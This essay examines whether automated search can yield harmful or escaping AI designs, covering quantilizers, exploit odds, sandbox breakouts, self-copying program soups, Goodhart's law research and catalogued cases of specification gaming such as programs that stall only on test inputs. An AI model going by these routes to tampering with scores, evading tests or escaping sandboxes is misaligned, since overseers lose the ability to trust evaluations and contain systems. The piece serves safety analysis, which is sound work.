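Carey tested the idea on three simple games, using recordings of human play as the base and giving the programs a score that differed from the true goal. In one game, a one-legged figure was meant to stay up and hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. Programs trained to maximise the score did so but did badly at the true goal, and the quantilizers beat them in all three games. Only the strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation of the human players, and only in the hopping game. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than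 imitation.

In a search over AI designs, useful designs may be rare in the base distribution, which would weaken the guarantee. If one candidate in ten is good enough, q can be 0.1, and the guarantee is useful because it limits the growth in expected harm to a factor of 10. If only one in 10^15 is good enough, reaching the good ones requires a q of about 10^-15, and the guarantee allows expected harm to grow by a factor of about 10^15.

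### The odds once something passes

Suppose the firm sets a pass mark and keeps drawing planners until one passes, however long that takes. The chance that a random planner is an exploit no longer matters much, because the firm will discard nearly all random planners. What matters is how common exploits are among the planners that pass. Let e be the base probability of an exploit that passes, and h the base probability of an honest solution, meaning a planner that passes by planning short rounds. Then:

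P(exploit | passed) = e / (e + h)

If e is 10^-12 and h is 10^-15, the first planner to pass will be an exploit about 99.9% of the time. If the two values are swapped, that falls to about 0.1%. Dividing both by 10^300 would make the search too long to finish in practice, but it would not change either percentage.

The quantilizer's bound is also exact in this case. Picking at random among the planners that pass amounts to quantilizing with q = e + h. The bound is the base probability of a passing exploit divided by q, or e / (e + h), which equals the actual chance of picking an exploit.

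The ratio can change with the difficulty of the task even if the sandbox stays the same. Honest planners that can handle a thousand addresses are much rarer than ones that can handle ten, but an exploit that overwrites the distance table works equally well for either number. Suppose e is 10^-12 in both versions of the task, while h is 10^-9 in the easy version and 10^-15 in the hard one. The share of exploits among passing planners then rises from 0.1% in the easy version to 99.9% in the hard one. Better scoring lowers this share. When Real and colleagues scored each program on many tasks, programs with one answer written into them stopped passing, which reduced e and left h largely unchanged.

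If breakouts are the concern, e should count only exploits that reach outside the environment, since many do not. If a breakout doesn't help a program pass, the probability that it appears in the winner is instead its frequency among the programs that pass. That may differ from its frequency among all programs. For example, planners that pass might more often contain code for writing files.

The same reasoning weakens the claim that dangerous designs are too rare to find. Capable AIs of any kind are astronomically rare among possible programs. Suppose a random program has a 10^-300 chance of being an honest, capable design and a 10^-301 chance of being a dangerous one that passes the same tests. A search that regularly produces capable AI already overcomes odds of about 10^300 to 1, so a further factor of ten is no great obstacle. If the search raised both probabilities by the same factor,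 about one in eleven of its successes would be dangerous.

The search method might be very good at finding honest designs and very bad at finding dangerous ones, in which case the search would be safe. But someone would have to demonstrate that something about the method or the score makes it so. Pointing out that dangerous designs are rare would not be enough, because the search has already found designs that are about as rare.

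### Small steps and isolated targets

Biologists have already had this argument with creationists, who calculate the chance that the parts of a working protein would fall into place all at once, even though evolution works step by step. Creationists get a figure such as one in 10^77 or one in 10^150 and conclude that proteins cannot have evolved. Segyges compares this to saying that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Evolution's task is also easier because things that work tend to resemble other things that work. The proteins with which human eyes detect red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could get one by modifying the other instead of assembling it from nothing.

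Segyges uses this argument mainly against the opposite conclusion about AI. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky stressed how many minds a trillion bits could specify, and in 2013 he wrote that a superintelligence with randomly generated goals would do nothing that people value. Segyges thinks this repeats the creationists' mistake, because engineers build AI from existing systems and human data rather than drawing a mind at random. Some defenders of the 2008 essay reply that Yudkowsky cited the size of the space only to show that hostile minds are possible, but segyges doubts that this is all he believes.

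The objection is sound against both conclusions. If the proportion of hostile minds among all possible minds can't show that AI will be hostile, then the proportion of harmless programs can't show that a search is safe. Segyges thinks the right question is which designs people can reach from the ones they have now. He is fairly optimistic, and finds it hard to see how incremental steps could suddenly go wrong unless researchers misjudge the size of a step or how well they understand what they have. That optimism needs separate support, because reusing parts that work makes useful designs easier to find, and may also make it easier to find exploits that closely resemble them.

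A simple example shows how much difference small steps can make. Suppose a search has a target of 1,000 bits and a score that counts how many are right. It starts with a random string, which will have about 500 bits wrong. In each trial, it flips one bit at random and keeps the change only if the score rises. When k bits are still wrong, a flip corrects one of them with probability k/1,000, so the next improvement takes 1,000/k trials on average. Adding these up for every k from 500 down to 1 gives about 6,800 trials to reach the target. A computer that tests a million strings a second would finish in less than a hundredth of a second.

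If the score instead rewards only the complete target, no flip changes the score until all 1,000 bits are right, so the search can't build on partial matches. It then needs something like 2^1000 trials, the same as blind guessing, even though the target has the same length and rarity in both cases.

Most real scores lie somewhere between these two. Suppose the score gives credit only for fully correct blocks of ten bits. A search that guesses one block at a time needs about 1,024 guesses for each of the 100 blocks, or about 100,000 in total. With blocks of 100 bits, it needs more than 10^30 guesses for the first block alone, which is more than the century-long search in the coin-toss calculation could make. The number of guesses depends mainly on the longest stretch the search must cross without any reward, and very little on the total length.

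The N × b bound requires each draw to come from the base distribution, so it doesn't apply to a step-by-step search, where every draw after the first starts from an earlier winner. A rare feature that raises the score can therefore spread quickly. In the standard model of natural selection, as Harris sets it out, each type's share of the population is multiplied every generation by the type's reproduction rate divided by the average rate. An exploit that starts as one-millionth of the population and reproduces twice as fast as everything else will make up about half of the population after 20 generations.

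In the same model, a high-scoring program does not always win, because mutation damages the offspring of successful programs, and damages some more than others. Harris gives a formula for a population on a single fitness peak. Applied to designs that vary in ten independent ways, it implies that a peak no wider than a typical mutation supports growth at only about 0.8% of its full height, while a peak ten times as wide supports about 61%. The narrow peak would have to be about 75 times as high to do equally well. An exploit that stops working after almost any change to its code could therefore lose to an honest planner that scores lower but keeps working when its code changes.

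### Which kind of landscape does a breakout have?

There is a good case that a serious breakout is an isolated target. Security engineers try to build barriers that don't reveal when an attempt has partly succeeded. An eight-letter password has about 209 billion possible values, and a well-made lock rejects a guess with seven correct letters just as it rejects one with none. If the lock confirmed each letter separately, 208 guesses would always be enough. The score also usually measures performance on the task, so finding an open network port doesn't raise a planner's score unless the planner can use the port to plan shorter rounds. A partial escape may even lower the score, since a program that tries to write to a forbidden folder often crashes.

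The case for a gradual path is strongest when breaking out improves the score. A planner that overwrites a few distances scores a little better, and one that overwrites more scores better still, so selection can favor each change from the first altered entry to the last. The barrier also has to be in good condition to block the search. An unlocked folder requires no password, so there may be only one unrewarded step between an ordinary planner and the first altered entry.

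The search can also favour the parts of a breakout because they are useful for other things. A program that manages a firm's computers needs to write files, connect to other machines, start programs and recover from errors, so a search that scores programs on this job will reward each of these abilities. A program with all of them is much closer to being able to copy itself elsewhere than a random string is. The code it still lacks, which the search doesn't reward, might be a few instructions long.

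This suggests that in today's sandboxes, how much selection changes the odds depends on the kind of breakout. Partial steps toward tampering with something that feeds into the score often raise the score themselves, so selection can favor them. This is usually not true of escaping to another computer and surviving there, unless the task has already rewarded most of the parts or the candidate can work out the missing steps for itself, which would make the escape a case of strategy.

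### Programs that learned to copy themselves

The experiments in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) bear directly on whether complicated behaviour can appear when no score rewards it. The researchers filled a computer's memory with a "primordial soup" of 131,072 random programs, each 64 characters long. The programs were written in an extension of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language, and could overwrite themselves and their partners. In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for a limited number of steps and cut it in two again. No step scored the programs or removed bad ones.

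In 40% of 1,000 such runs, programs that copied themselves had taken over the soup within about 16,000 rounds. To test whether these replicators had been there from the start, the researchers stopped the runs after 128 rounds. Replicators had taken over only 3 of 1,000 soups by then, compared with 22% of soups in which the researchers had planted one hand-written replicator. Random mutation did not seem to be the cause either, since replicators took over in about half of the runs without it. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly because the programs were rewriting themselves and one another.

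Members of the same team at Google have since revised that conclusion. The first experiments could detect replicators only once they had taken over. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that repeatedly runs each program against random partners and checks that its copies still work. In a soup, a replicator appeared after about 5 million tested programs. Drawing programs at random took about 29 million, only about six times as many. Chance alone can therefore readily produce the first replicator, and the interactions matter mostly for what happens next. When the researchers blocked the programs from combining copied pieces, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

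SUBLEQ is a language with a single instruction, and the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write in it was 60 characters long. They also designed a variant in which 25 characters were enough. Soups in both languages stayed almost completely random after billions of executions. A replicator planted by hand often took over quickly, so the environment favoured copying as strongly as in the other soups, but the programs had no way of reaching a replicator on their own. In a version of another language, Forth, a single character can copy itself. Replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds, and the one-character replicators developed into programs that copied their whole length.

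These results support both sides of the argument about rarity. SUBLEQ shows that a target can be well out of a search's reach even if it would spread once someone put it there, and Forth shows that a very short program can be the first step towards a more elaborate one. The soups also expose a gap in the premise that nothing in the score favours a breakout. Replicators spread in them without any score, because a program that copies itself becomes more common even if nothing rewards it. Running each candidate in a separate sandbox prevents this, but letting candidates write to shared storage may allow it. The replicators were not breakouts, however, because they copied themselves inside an environment built to allow it and had no barrier to get past.

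### When a language model writes the proposals

All of these odds depend on the base distribution, and small changes to it can have large effects. Knierim and colleagues changed only how often each character appeared in their random programs. Most characters in their language do nothing, so they made half of the characters either working instructions or the number 64, which helps a program start copying at the right place. Replicators then turned up once in 94,000 programs, about 300 times as often as before.

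Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, had found much the same in Avida, the simulated world of self-copying programs. One hand-written replicator there is 15 instructions long, and the chance of generating exactly that program at random is about 6 × 10^-22. Finding it would take roughly 50,000 years at a billion programs a second. But when they tested a billion random programs of that length, 58 could copy themselves, because only about five instructions' worth of information has to be right. They then counted how often each instruction occurred in those 58 and drew another billion programs with the same frequencies. Of these, 14,495 could copy themselves, about 250 times as many. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that random search has also produced replicators outside these two systems, as Koza had earlier found self-copying programs this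 way in Lisp, an ordinary programming language.

Theory allows for larger gains. *Information-theoretic considerations concerning the origin of life* (2014) calculated that changing the instruction frequencies could raise the chance of finding a replicator with about 70 bits of information to 8.8 × 10^-8. But the gain depends on which instructions are favored. Adami and LaBar point out that if the frequencies leave out the instruction for splitting off a finished copy, the search would never find a replicator.

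Matching the frequencies of single characters improves the odds only to a limited extent. Adami and LaBar calculated that monkeys typing with the right letter frequencies would be about 46,700 times as likely to produce the first 30 characters of Hamlet's soliloquy. Since the odds start at one in 3 × 10^42, the monkeys would still fail. Adami and LaBar suggested using the frequencies of letter pairs as well. A language model takes this idea about as far as it can go by choosing each word based on all the text before it.

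When a language model proposes the candidates, b therefore depends on that model and its instructions. Suppose a model writes a well-known exploit once in 10,000 proposals. A search that makes 100,000 proposals will include about ten copies of it. If the exploit passes the tests and honest solutions are rarer than it is, the first candidate to pass is more likely to be the exploit than an honest solution.

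The model also makes honest solutions more common, often by a very large factor, so the ratio of exploits to honest solutions could move either way. A model trained on good code will probably produce honest solutions far more often than exploits when the task is familiar and the evaluator is sound. If nobody has solved the task, the training data contain no solution to imitate, but they may well contain tricks for fooling that type of evaluator. The distribution of proposals also changes during the search. Because the model reads earlier high scorers before it writes, a single successful exploit in the database can make the next proposals more likely to resemble it.

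This also complicates quantilizers, because their guarantee is only relative to the base. Taylor's idea works best when the base is something like ordinary human behaviour. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer built on a generative model loses the formal guarantee of being not much worse than normal human actions. Drawing on the actions of very capable agents is also riskier, because some of those agents may be deceptive. The same post adds that quantilizing a model's output is expensive and applies only a few bits of selection, so a developer would probably get more from a larger model. A quantilizer may still be safer than unrestrained optimisation, but only if the base is safe.

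With a language model, engineers can measure b by sampling. They can draw proposals without selection, run them in a secure place and count the breakouts. As with the firm's test runs, 10,000 proposals with no breakouts would put the upper limit on b at about 3 in 10,000. But if the search then keeps the best of 1,000 proposals, the N × b bound is 0.3, which is too high to be reassuring. To lower the bound to one in a million, the engineers would need about three billion proposals with no breakouts. Even that would cover only one round of selection, because later proposals come from a model that has been given the winners.

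Language models also change which targets count as isolated. A search that flips one bit at a time cannot cross 100 unrewarded bits, but a language model can write the missing lines in a single proposal if it has learned them elsewhere. Harris expects AI systems that design their successors to take still larger steps, so that each successor may have little in common with its parent. In such searches, the distance between an honest program and a breakout depends on what the proposing system has already learned, and a single edit may produce a breakout that random mutation would not reach in the lifetime of the universe.

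## Can a search break unstated constraints when nothing in it intends to?

The delivery firm assumes that its vans will obey one-way signs, but its score measures only the length of a round, and obeying the signs often makes a round longer. Planners that ignore the signs will therefore tend to score better, and a search that keeps the best of 1,024 candidates will favour them. The winning planner can break the constraint even if no candidate represents a sign, a law or a driver.

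### What happens to whatever the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. In their model, a person wants more of several features of the world, but resources are limited, so past some point raising one feature means lowering another. The person gives a robot a score that counts only some of the features, and the robot changes the world step by step until the score is as high as it can go. The proof assumes nothing about how the robot works except that it raises the score, so it applies to a blind search as well as to a scheming machine.

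The paper first proves that if the process settles, every feature missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value. If one of those features were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase a feature that the score includes, and score higher, so the process could not have settled.

Suppose a budget of 10 has to cover three things, x, y and z. The true value is ln x + ln y + ln z, so each extra unit of anything is worth less than the one before, and running out of any of them is infinitely bad. The best division gives each a third of the budget, but the search's score is only ln x + ln y. The search starts with most of the budget in z and moves portions of it wherever they raise the score.

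| z | x and y (each) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.00 | 2.08 |
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.41 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| 0.1 | 4.95 | 3.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 4.995 | 3.22 | −1.39 |
| 0.000001 | just under 5 | 3.22 | −10.60 |

At first the score and the true value rise together, because x and y start out too low. Once z drops below 3.33, the score keeps rising but the true value falls. As z falls from 0.1 to 0.000001, the score gains about 0.02 and the true value loses more than 11. The score is highest when x and y are both 5 and z is 0, but the true value falls without limit as z approaches 0.

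The logarithm makes this example unusually harsh. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration is an online content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they score only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. Optimising the score first raises the total to 20, when all four are at 5. If none of them can go below zero, optimisation ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1, the other two at 0, and a total of about 14.1. The users end up worse off than at the start, but by a finite amount.

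The main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Loosely, a large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or bad. At least one feature missing from the score must also be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. When both conditions hold, optimising any fixed, incomplete score eventually pushes the true value below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to meet the first condition in a large class of cases, where each feature contributes separately to value and to resource use. Diminishing returns here means that each further unit of a feature adds less value for the resources it uses.

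### When the loss does not happen

The conditions leave several ways out, and the budget example can show what each is worth.

Sometimes the quantity missing from the score doesn't depend on the same resources as the score. If x and y share the budget of 10 while z has separate funding, lowering z doesn't raise the score. Similarly, a search over routes will not strip the paint off the firm's vans, because the planners have no use for it. But protecting z doesn't raise the score either, so z could still drift by chance.

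A missing quantity may also be tied to one that the score includes. Suppose z can never be less than half of x, as when every extra van needs some maintenance to run. The search then settles at about x = 3.33, y = 5 and z = 1.67, for a true value of 3.32, not far below the best possible 3.61, even though z adds nothing to the score. An outside rule that keeps z at 1 or more has a similar effect. The search drives z down to exactly 1 and stops at a true value of 3.01, which is still better than the 2.08 it started with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that driving the missing features to their minimum need not be a bad outcome.

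The search can also stop early. In the table's example, the true value stays above its starting level until z falls to about 0.34, when the score has reached 98% of its maximum. But it is hard to know when to stop. The true value peaks when the score is at 2.41, about three-quarters of the way up, and the score keeps rising smoothly past that point, so someone watching only the score would not see that the true value had started to fall.

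Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also consider a person who watches the world and changes the score at intervals. At the start of the budget example, an extra unit of x or y adds about eight times as much value as one of z, so scoring only x and y is sensible. Once z has become the scarcest, the score should include it. They prove that this kind of updating gives steady improvement, at least for a while, if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. Without the assumption about waste, the only strategy with a guarantee is to switch the robot off at once. A search that runs overnight against a fixed score gets no such updates, though its designers can inspect the result in the morning before the vans leave.

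### When the score is right but noisy

A score can also measure the right thing with some error. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Researchers have recently modeled the score as the true value plus an error, and studied what happens to the true value as selection gets stricter.

The answer depends heavily on how often the error takes extreme values. If the error follows a bell curve, large errors are extremely rare. If the true value also follows a bell curve of the same width, independent of the error, a planner that scores 6 above average is on average 3 better than an ordinary planner, and error accounts for the other 3. On average, half of any gain in the score is then real, however strict the selection. If the error is instead heavy-tailed, as financial returns are, its extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve.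 An enormous score then nearly always reflects one enormous error and is hardly any evidence that the candidate is good.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved both halves of this for independent errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the pass mark rises. With a sufficiently heavy-tailed error, the expected true value returns to that of a candidate picked at random. They call the second outcome catastrophic, which is misleading here because the selection is wasted but the winner is, on average, no worse than a random draw.

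Kwa and colleagues mainly study a safeguard that developers use when training language models on human ratings. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings and scores the language model's answers. The developers penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can't be relied on when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. If the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³, a model that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers raises its average score by at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.0004 bits. With an exponential tail, the divergence would be about 14 bits. A heavy tail therefore allows a model to look almost unchanged on average while nearly all of its extra reward comes from a few vastly overrated answers.

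Selection can make the winner worse on average than an unselected candidate only if its errors favour bad candidates. Errors that are independent of a candidate's true value can make selection useless but not harmful, because a better candidate is still at least as likely to pass as a worse one. The candidates that pass are therefore at least as good on average as the pool.

The budget example has this kind of error. Its score exceeds the true value by −ln z, which grows as z approaches zero. When a missing quantity competes with the score in this way, the same choices cause both the error and the harm. The planner that ignores one-way signs is similar, because the choice that makes its round look good also makes it dangerous.

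There is little evidence about real scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models by scoring tens of thousands of text samples and by searching for strings with unusually high rewards. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Both models were small even by 2024 standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Kwa and colleagues point out that Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising a reward model too hard lowers quality, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors are not independent.

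They give a small example of how dependence can spoil a light-tailed score. The true value follows a bell curve, and the error is zero except for mediocre candidates, whose errors vary widely. Under strict selection nearly every winner is a mediocre candidate with a lucky error, because excellent candidates have no luck to draw on. The true value then stays bounded instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it works out at 1, the top of the mediocre range.)

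### Is severe failure the default?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) go much further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation, a "plausible default" is the severe case, in which pushing the score higher makes the true value fall. Nobody can write down everything people want, so the score will always differ from the goal, and the difference can grow along any of the many dimensions the score leaves free. Since nobody can tell in advance when the true value will start to fall, they conclude that developers need a firm limit on optimisation.

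The mathematics they cite comes from two papers. The first, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further selection is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It also constructs a case in which the harm is unlimited, by giving the worst candidates the heaviest-tailed errors. Its rough rule for how selective one can safely be is strict when errors are heavy-tailed. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, one should keep at least the top 14% of candidates. Safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, and by the same rule the delivery firm's best of 1,024 would require about 0.9999995. With bell-curve errors and a correlation of 0.99, the score remains informative down to roughly the best one in 50 billion.

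Maier and colleagues say that avoiding severe failure requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's first theorem is a counterexample. In it, the goal lies between 0 and 1, so it has no tail, while the error follows an exponential distribution. If the average error is 0.05, the goal's true value climbs to about 0.95 as selection gets stricter and then stays there, so further selection brings no benefit but does no harm.

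The second paper, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drops the assumption that error and goal are independent. When both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error does, they find that the true value keeps rising without limit, even though the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates fades to nothing. They call this outcome benign. Their formula for the expected true value above a high pass mark m is

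E(true value) ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. The result is positive whenever a + c is, and a + c is just the covariance between the goal and the score. With bell curves, then, any score that was positively correlated with the goal to begin with stays useful however hard one selects.

Majka and El-Mhamdi do find severe failure in another case, where the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the true value is smallest. Strict selection then drives the true value to its minimum. But they constructed the example to have that property, so it shows that severe failure is possible, not that it is common.

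This leaves the claim about the default outcome unproven. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold for specific families of distributions, and that the tail of the error can't be measured when nobody can write the goal down. Not knowing which case applies is a good reason for caution and supports their call to leave a safety margin, but it doesn't show that the worst case is the most likely. Their argument about free dimensions is better, and is essentially Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's point about missing features. It applies to a given search if those features compete with the score, as a great many probably do for a powerful system acting in the open world, and far fewer do for a route planner.

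### Would a random plan that works kill everyone?

Rob Bensinger takes the worry to its extreme in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that could be written down, with shorter plans more likely. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technical goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed. Bensinger thinks carrying out such a plan would kill every human being with very high probability.

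He gives three reasons. A goal this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. Whatever its final goal, a plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes potential threats along the way. People are both a resource and a potential threat, since their bodies and food supply are usable matter and they might build a rival AI. On this view, the danger comes from the task, whether or not the machine has feelings or is an "agent" in some special sense. The argument is therefore relevant to blind search, because a plan could contain all these steps without anyone intending harm.

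The second reason needs more support than Bensinger gives it. Extra steps make a plan longer, and so rarer under his own weighting. Suppose the steps for seizing resources take 20 bits to write, which makes plans that include them about a million times rarer. If they raise the chance of success from one in 10^12 to one in 10^4, plans that seize resources will outnumber the others among successful plans by about 100 to 1. If plans without those steps instead succeed once in a million tries, only about one successful plan in 10,000 will seize resources. The earlier comparison of exploits with honest solutions depended on the same kind of ratio. Bensinger is in effect claiming that for sufficiently hard goals, most successful plans seize resources, which may be true but is not obvious from the size of the space.

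The more basic objection is that nobody picks plans this way. A great many of the possible programs that sort a list correctly also do something else, but the ones in everyday use do not, because programmers wrote them by modifying programs they understood. As with the counts of possible minds, the answer depends on which designs a real search can reach and how often it generates each.

Bensinger argues that current machine learning is, in the ways that matter, more like drawing a random plan than like asking a civilisation of brilliant humans for one, though he acknowledges in a footnote that neither is a good approximation. Training on human text doesn't reassure him either, because a system can predict people without being built like a person, just as a weather model need not be a cloud. He expects systems that can predict people to do it by alien means.

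That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks imitation makes an AI human, but it gives weaker support to the idea that an AI's plan is like a random draw. A language model asked for a research plan will mostly write something like the research plans in its training data, however it works internally. Bensinger's picture fits best when a strong search pursues a goal so hard that imitating human plans would not come near achieving it.

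One reader of the post objected that a plan has to be feasible, so an AI that does not expect to overpower humanity will not plan to, and may choose an easier way to get resources. Another said that the argument assumes the AI has the opportunity to act, and compared a new AI on a company's servers to a naked human dropped among wolves. A third replied that companies competing for profit would willingly give an AI the access it needed. Bensinger's thought experiment does not settle this disagreement, because it covers only plans that would succeed and assumes that someone presses a button to carry them out. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat access to the outside world as a separate condition and insist that each step from a first failure to extinction needs its own evidence.

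### Breaking a constraint and breaking out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot rearranges things within the limits of what is possible and never escapes from anything. Their theorem explains how a search can ignore unstated constraints such as one-way signs, but it doesn't model a sandbox or give the probability that a candidate will escape one.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, describe what a model would need to be more informative. They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, without taking a position on whether it is true. They list four ways an AI might get around its restrictions, and a useful model has to allow for at least one of them. One way is to tamper with the restriction itself, which is possible only if the restriction is part of the world the AI can act on. Simple thought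 experiments often leave this possibility out. If the rules of a simulated game exist outside the game, no move can change them. A sandbox on a real computer is different because it consists of files, permissions and code on the same machine as the candidate.

Selection favours a breakout only if a candidate can take an action that has an effect outside its environment and taking that action improves its score. The van planner that overwrote its distance table met both conditions, because the folder was unlocked and the table fed into the score.

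If the folder is unlocked but contains only old holiday photographs, writing to it does not improve the score, so selection does not favour it. If the distance table is in the folder but the folder is locked, no candidate can collect the reward unless the lock has a flaw. The reward is still there, however, so the search will favour any candidate that happens on a flaw, even if the engineers do not know about it. It is safer to remove the reward as well, for example by having the scoring program use a separate copy of the table that no candidate can alter.

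A search gives breakouts no advantage if it has neither a channel for them nor a reward for them, however strong its selection pressure. However, programs that can copy themselves into shared storage may spread without any score, as the self-copying programs in the soup experiments did. A candidate that can model its situation might also try to break out for its own purposes, which would make the breakout strategic.

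A broken constraint can be dangerous even in a perfect sandbox. A route planner that ignores one-way signs can obey every sandbox rule, since showing a route on a driver's screen is an approved output. The harm happens when the driver follows the route. A stricter sandbox wouldn't help, but scoring routes on whether they obey the signs would.

An unexpected solution doesn't have to be harmful. Suppose the winning planner sends a van past three customers and serves them on the way back. The firm's dispatchers had assumed that a van should stop at the nearest address first, but no one had included that assumption in the score. The search broke it because doing so made the round shorter. If the customers don't mind waiting and the driver doesn't object, the firm loses nothing by dropping the assumption. But the score can't be used to tell this planner from the one that sends a van the wrong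 way down a street, because both shorten the round.

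## What unintended solutions have automated searches found?

Automated searches were producing unintended solutions long before language models wrote code. Researchers published few of them because they saw them as bugs to fix before the real experiment could start. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such results from people who evolve programs and simulated creatures. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) extends the collection to the rest of machine learning. It presents 26 accounts, 16 of them newly documented, and mostly leaves out staged tests of whether an AI would misbehave.

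### Circuits that used their surroundings

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. Each candidate configured 100 of the chip's logic cells, and its score measured how well it could tell a low tone from a higher one. The winner did this very well, but it included a few cells with no wired path to the output. The circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled those cells, and also when he moved the same design to another part of the chip.

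Digital designers assume that cells affect one another only through their wires. Thompson's score did not enforce this assumption, and he tested every candidate on real silicon, so evolution could keep any physical effect that helped. The odd cells were there because selection had kept them. Thompson had dropped the usual design rules to see what evolution would do without them, so he was less surprised than some of his successors.

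In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, without capacitors, the parts that normally set the timing. Their score rewarded circuits for producing any measurable signal, matching a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second, and holding that frequency steady. One circuit scored almost perfectly, yet on an oscilloscope its frequency jumped about. In Dharna and colleagues' retelling, the search had produced a radio, which used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory and then amplified them.

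The unstated constraint was that the circuit should generate its own wave. The score measured steadiness over only two thousandths of a second, and some of the radio signals were steady for that long. It also gave credit for any output, even noise, so evolution could gradually turn a poor amplifier into a good one. This is another case of selection. The circuit took in signals from outside and had no reported effect there, so it didn't break out, but the researchers had misjudged the boundary of their experiment.

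In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures, scoring them on how fast their centre of mass moved horizontally. He hoped they would learn to walk, but they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by trial and error to earn more reward, later produced bodies that exploited a simulator in much the same way. An evolutionary search also found that a six-legged robot could travel upside down without using its feet, and a different method produced a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips. Dharna and colleagues conclude that these exploits do not depend on any particular search method. The repetition is also good evidence that the exploits were not luck, because unrelated searches would rarely find such similar tricks unless those tricks scored well.

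In 2001, Claus Wilke and colleagues were studying self-copying programs and wanted to block every mutation that made a program copy itself faster. They ran each mutant alone in a test environment and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test environment's particular inputs.

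Dharna and colleagues describe this as strategic behaviour that shows an understanding of the test. But selection can explain it without any mutant knowing what the test was for. A mutant that happened to stall on the test inputs would pass the filter whatever it did elsewhere, and the fastest copiers among those that passed would leave the most descendants.

### Cases from modern machine learning

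Mikayel Samvelyan, Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained neural networks to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II, with a separate network controlling each soldier. Rewards rose in early runs, and the researchers took this for progress until they watched the battles. The soldiers were running out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over and fought for them. The reward depended on how the battle went, regardless of whether the networks or the built-in AI fought it, so selection favoured running away. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

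An unintended solution with more steps appeared in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. Martin Klissarov and colleagues gave their AI player extra rewards for what a language model rated as progress. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The player succeeded 40% of the time, and no earlier method had come close, but the researchers found that it never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called the yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made the player's character hallucinate and see every monster change shape at random from moment to moment. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the scoring program recorded a success because it checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the character.

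Earlier algorithms had not found this trick in the same game. The researchers suspected that theirs did because the extra rewards made it explore more thoroughly. If so, a stronger search can find exploits that a weaker one misses, and a scoring program may have gone years without being exploited only because no search was good enough.

One of the 26 accounts involves dangerous machinery. Researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a network to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place inside a fusion reactor. The network astonished the physicists by keeping the plasma stable, but it did so partly with coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists asked the team not to use that controller again. Any engineer would have known to avoid this strain, but the training score didn't account for it. The team removed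 those coils from the network's control and retrained it successfully. The first controller violated an important constraint without having to break out of its system, because the researchers had connected it to the coils.

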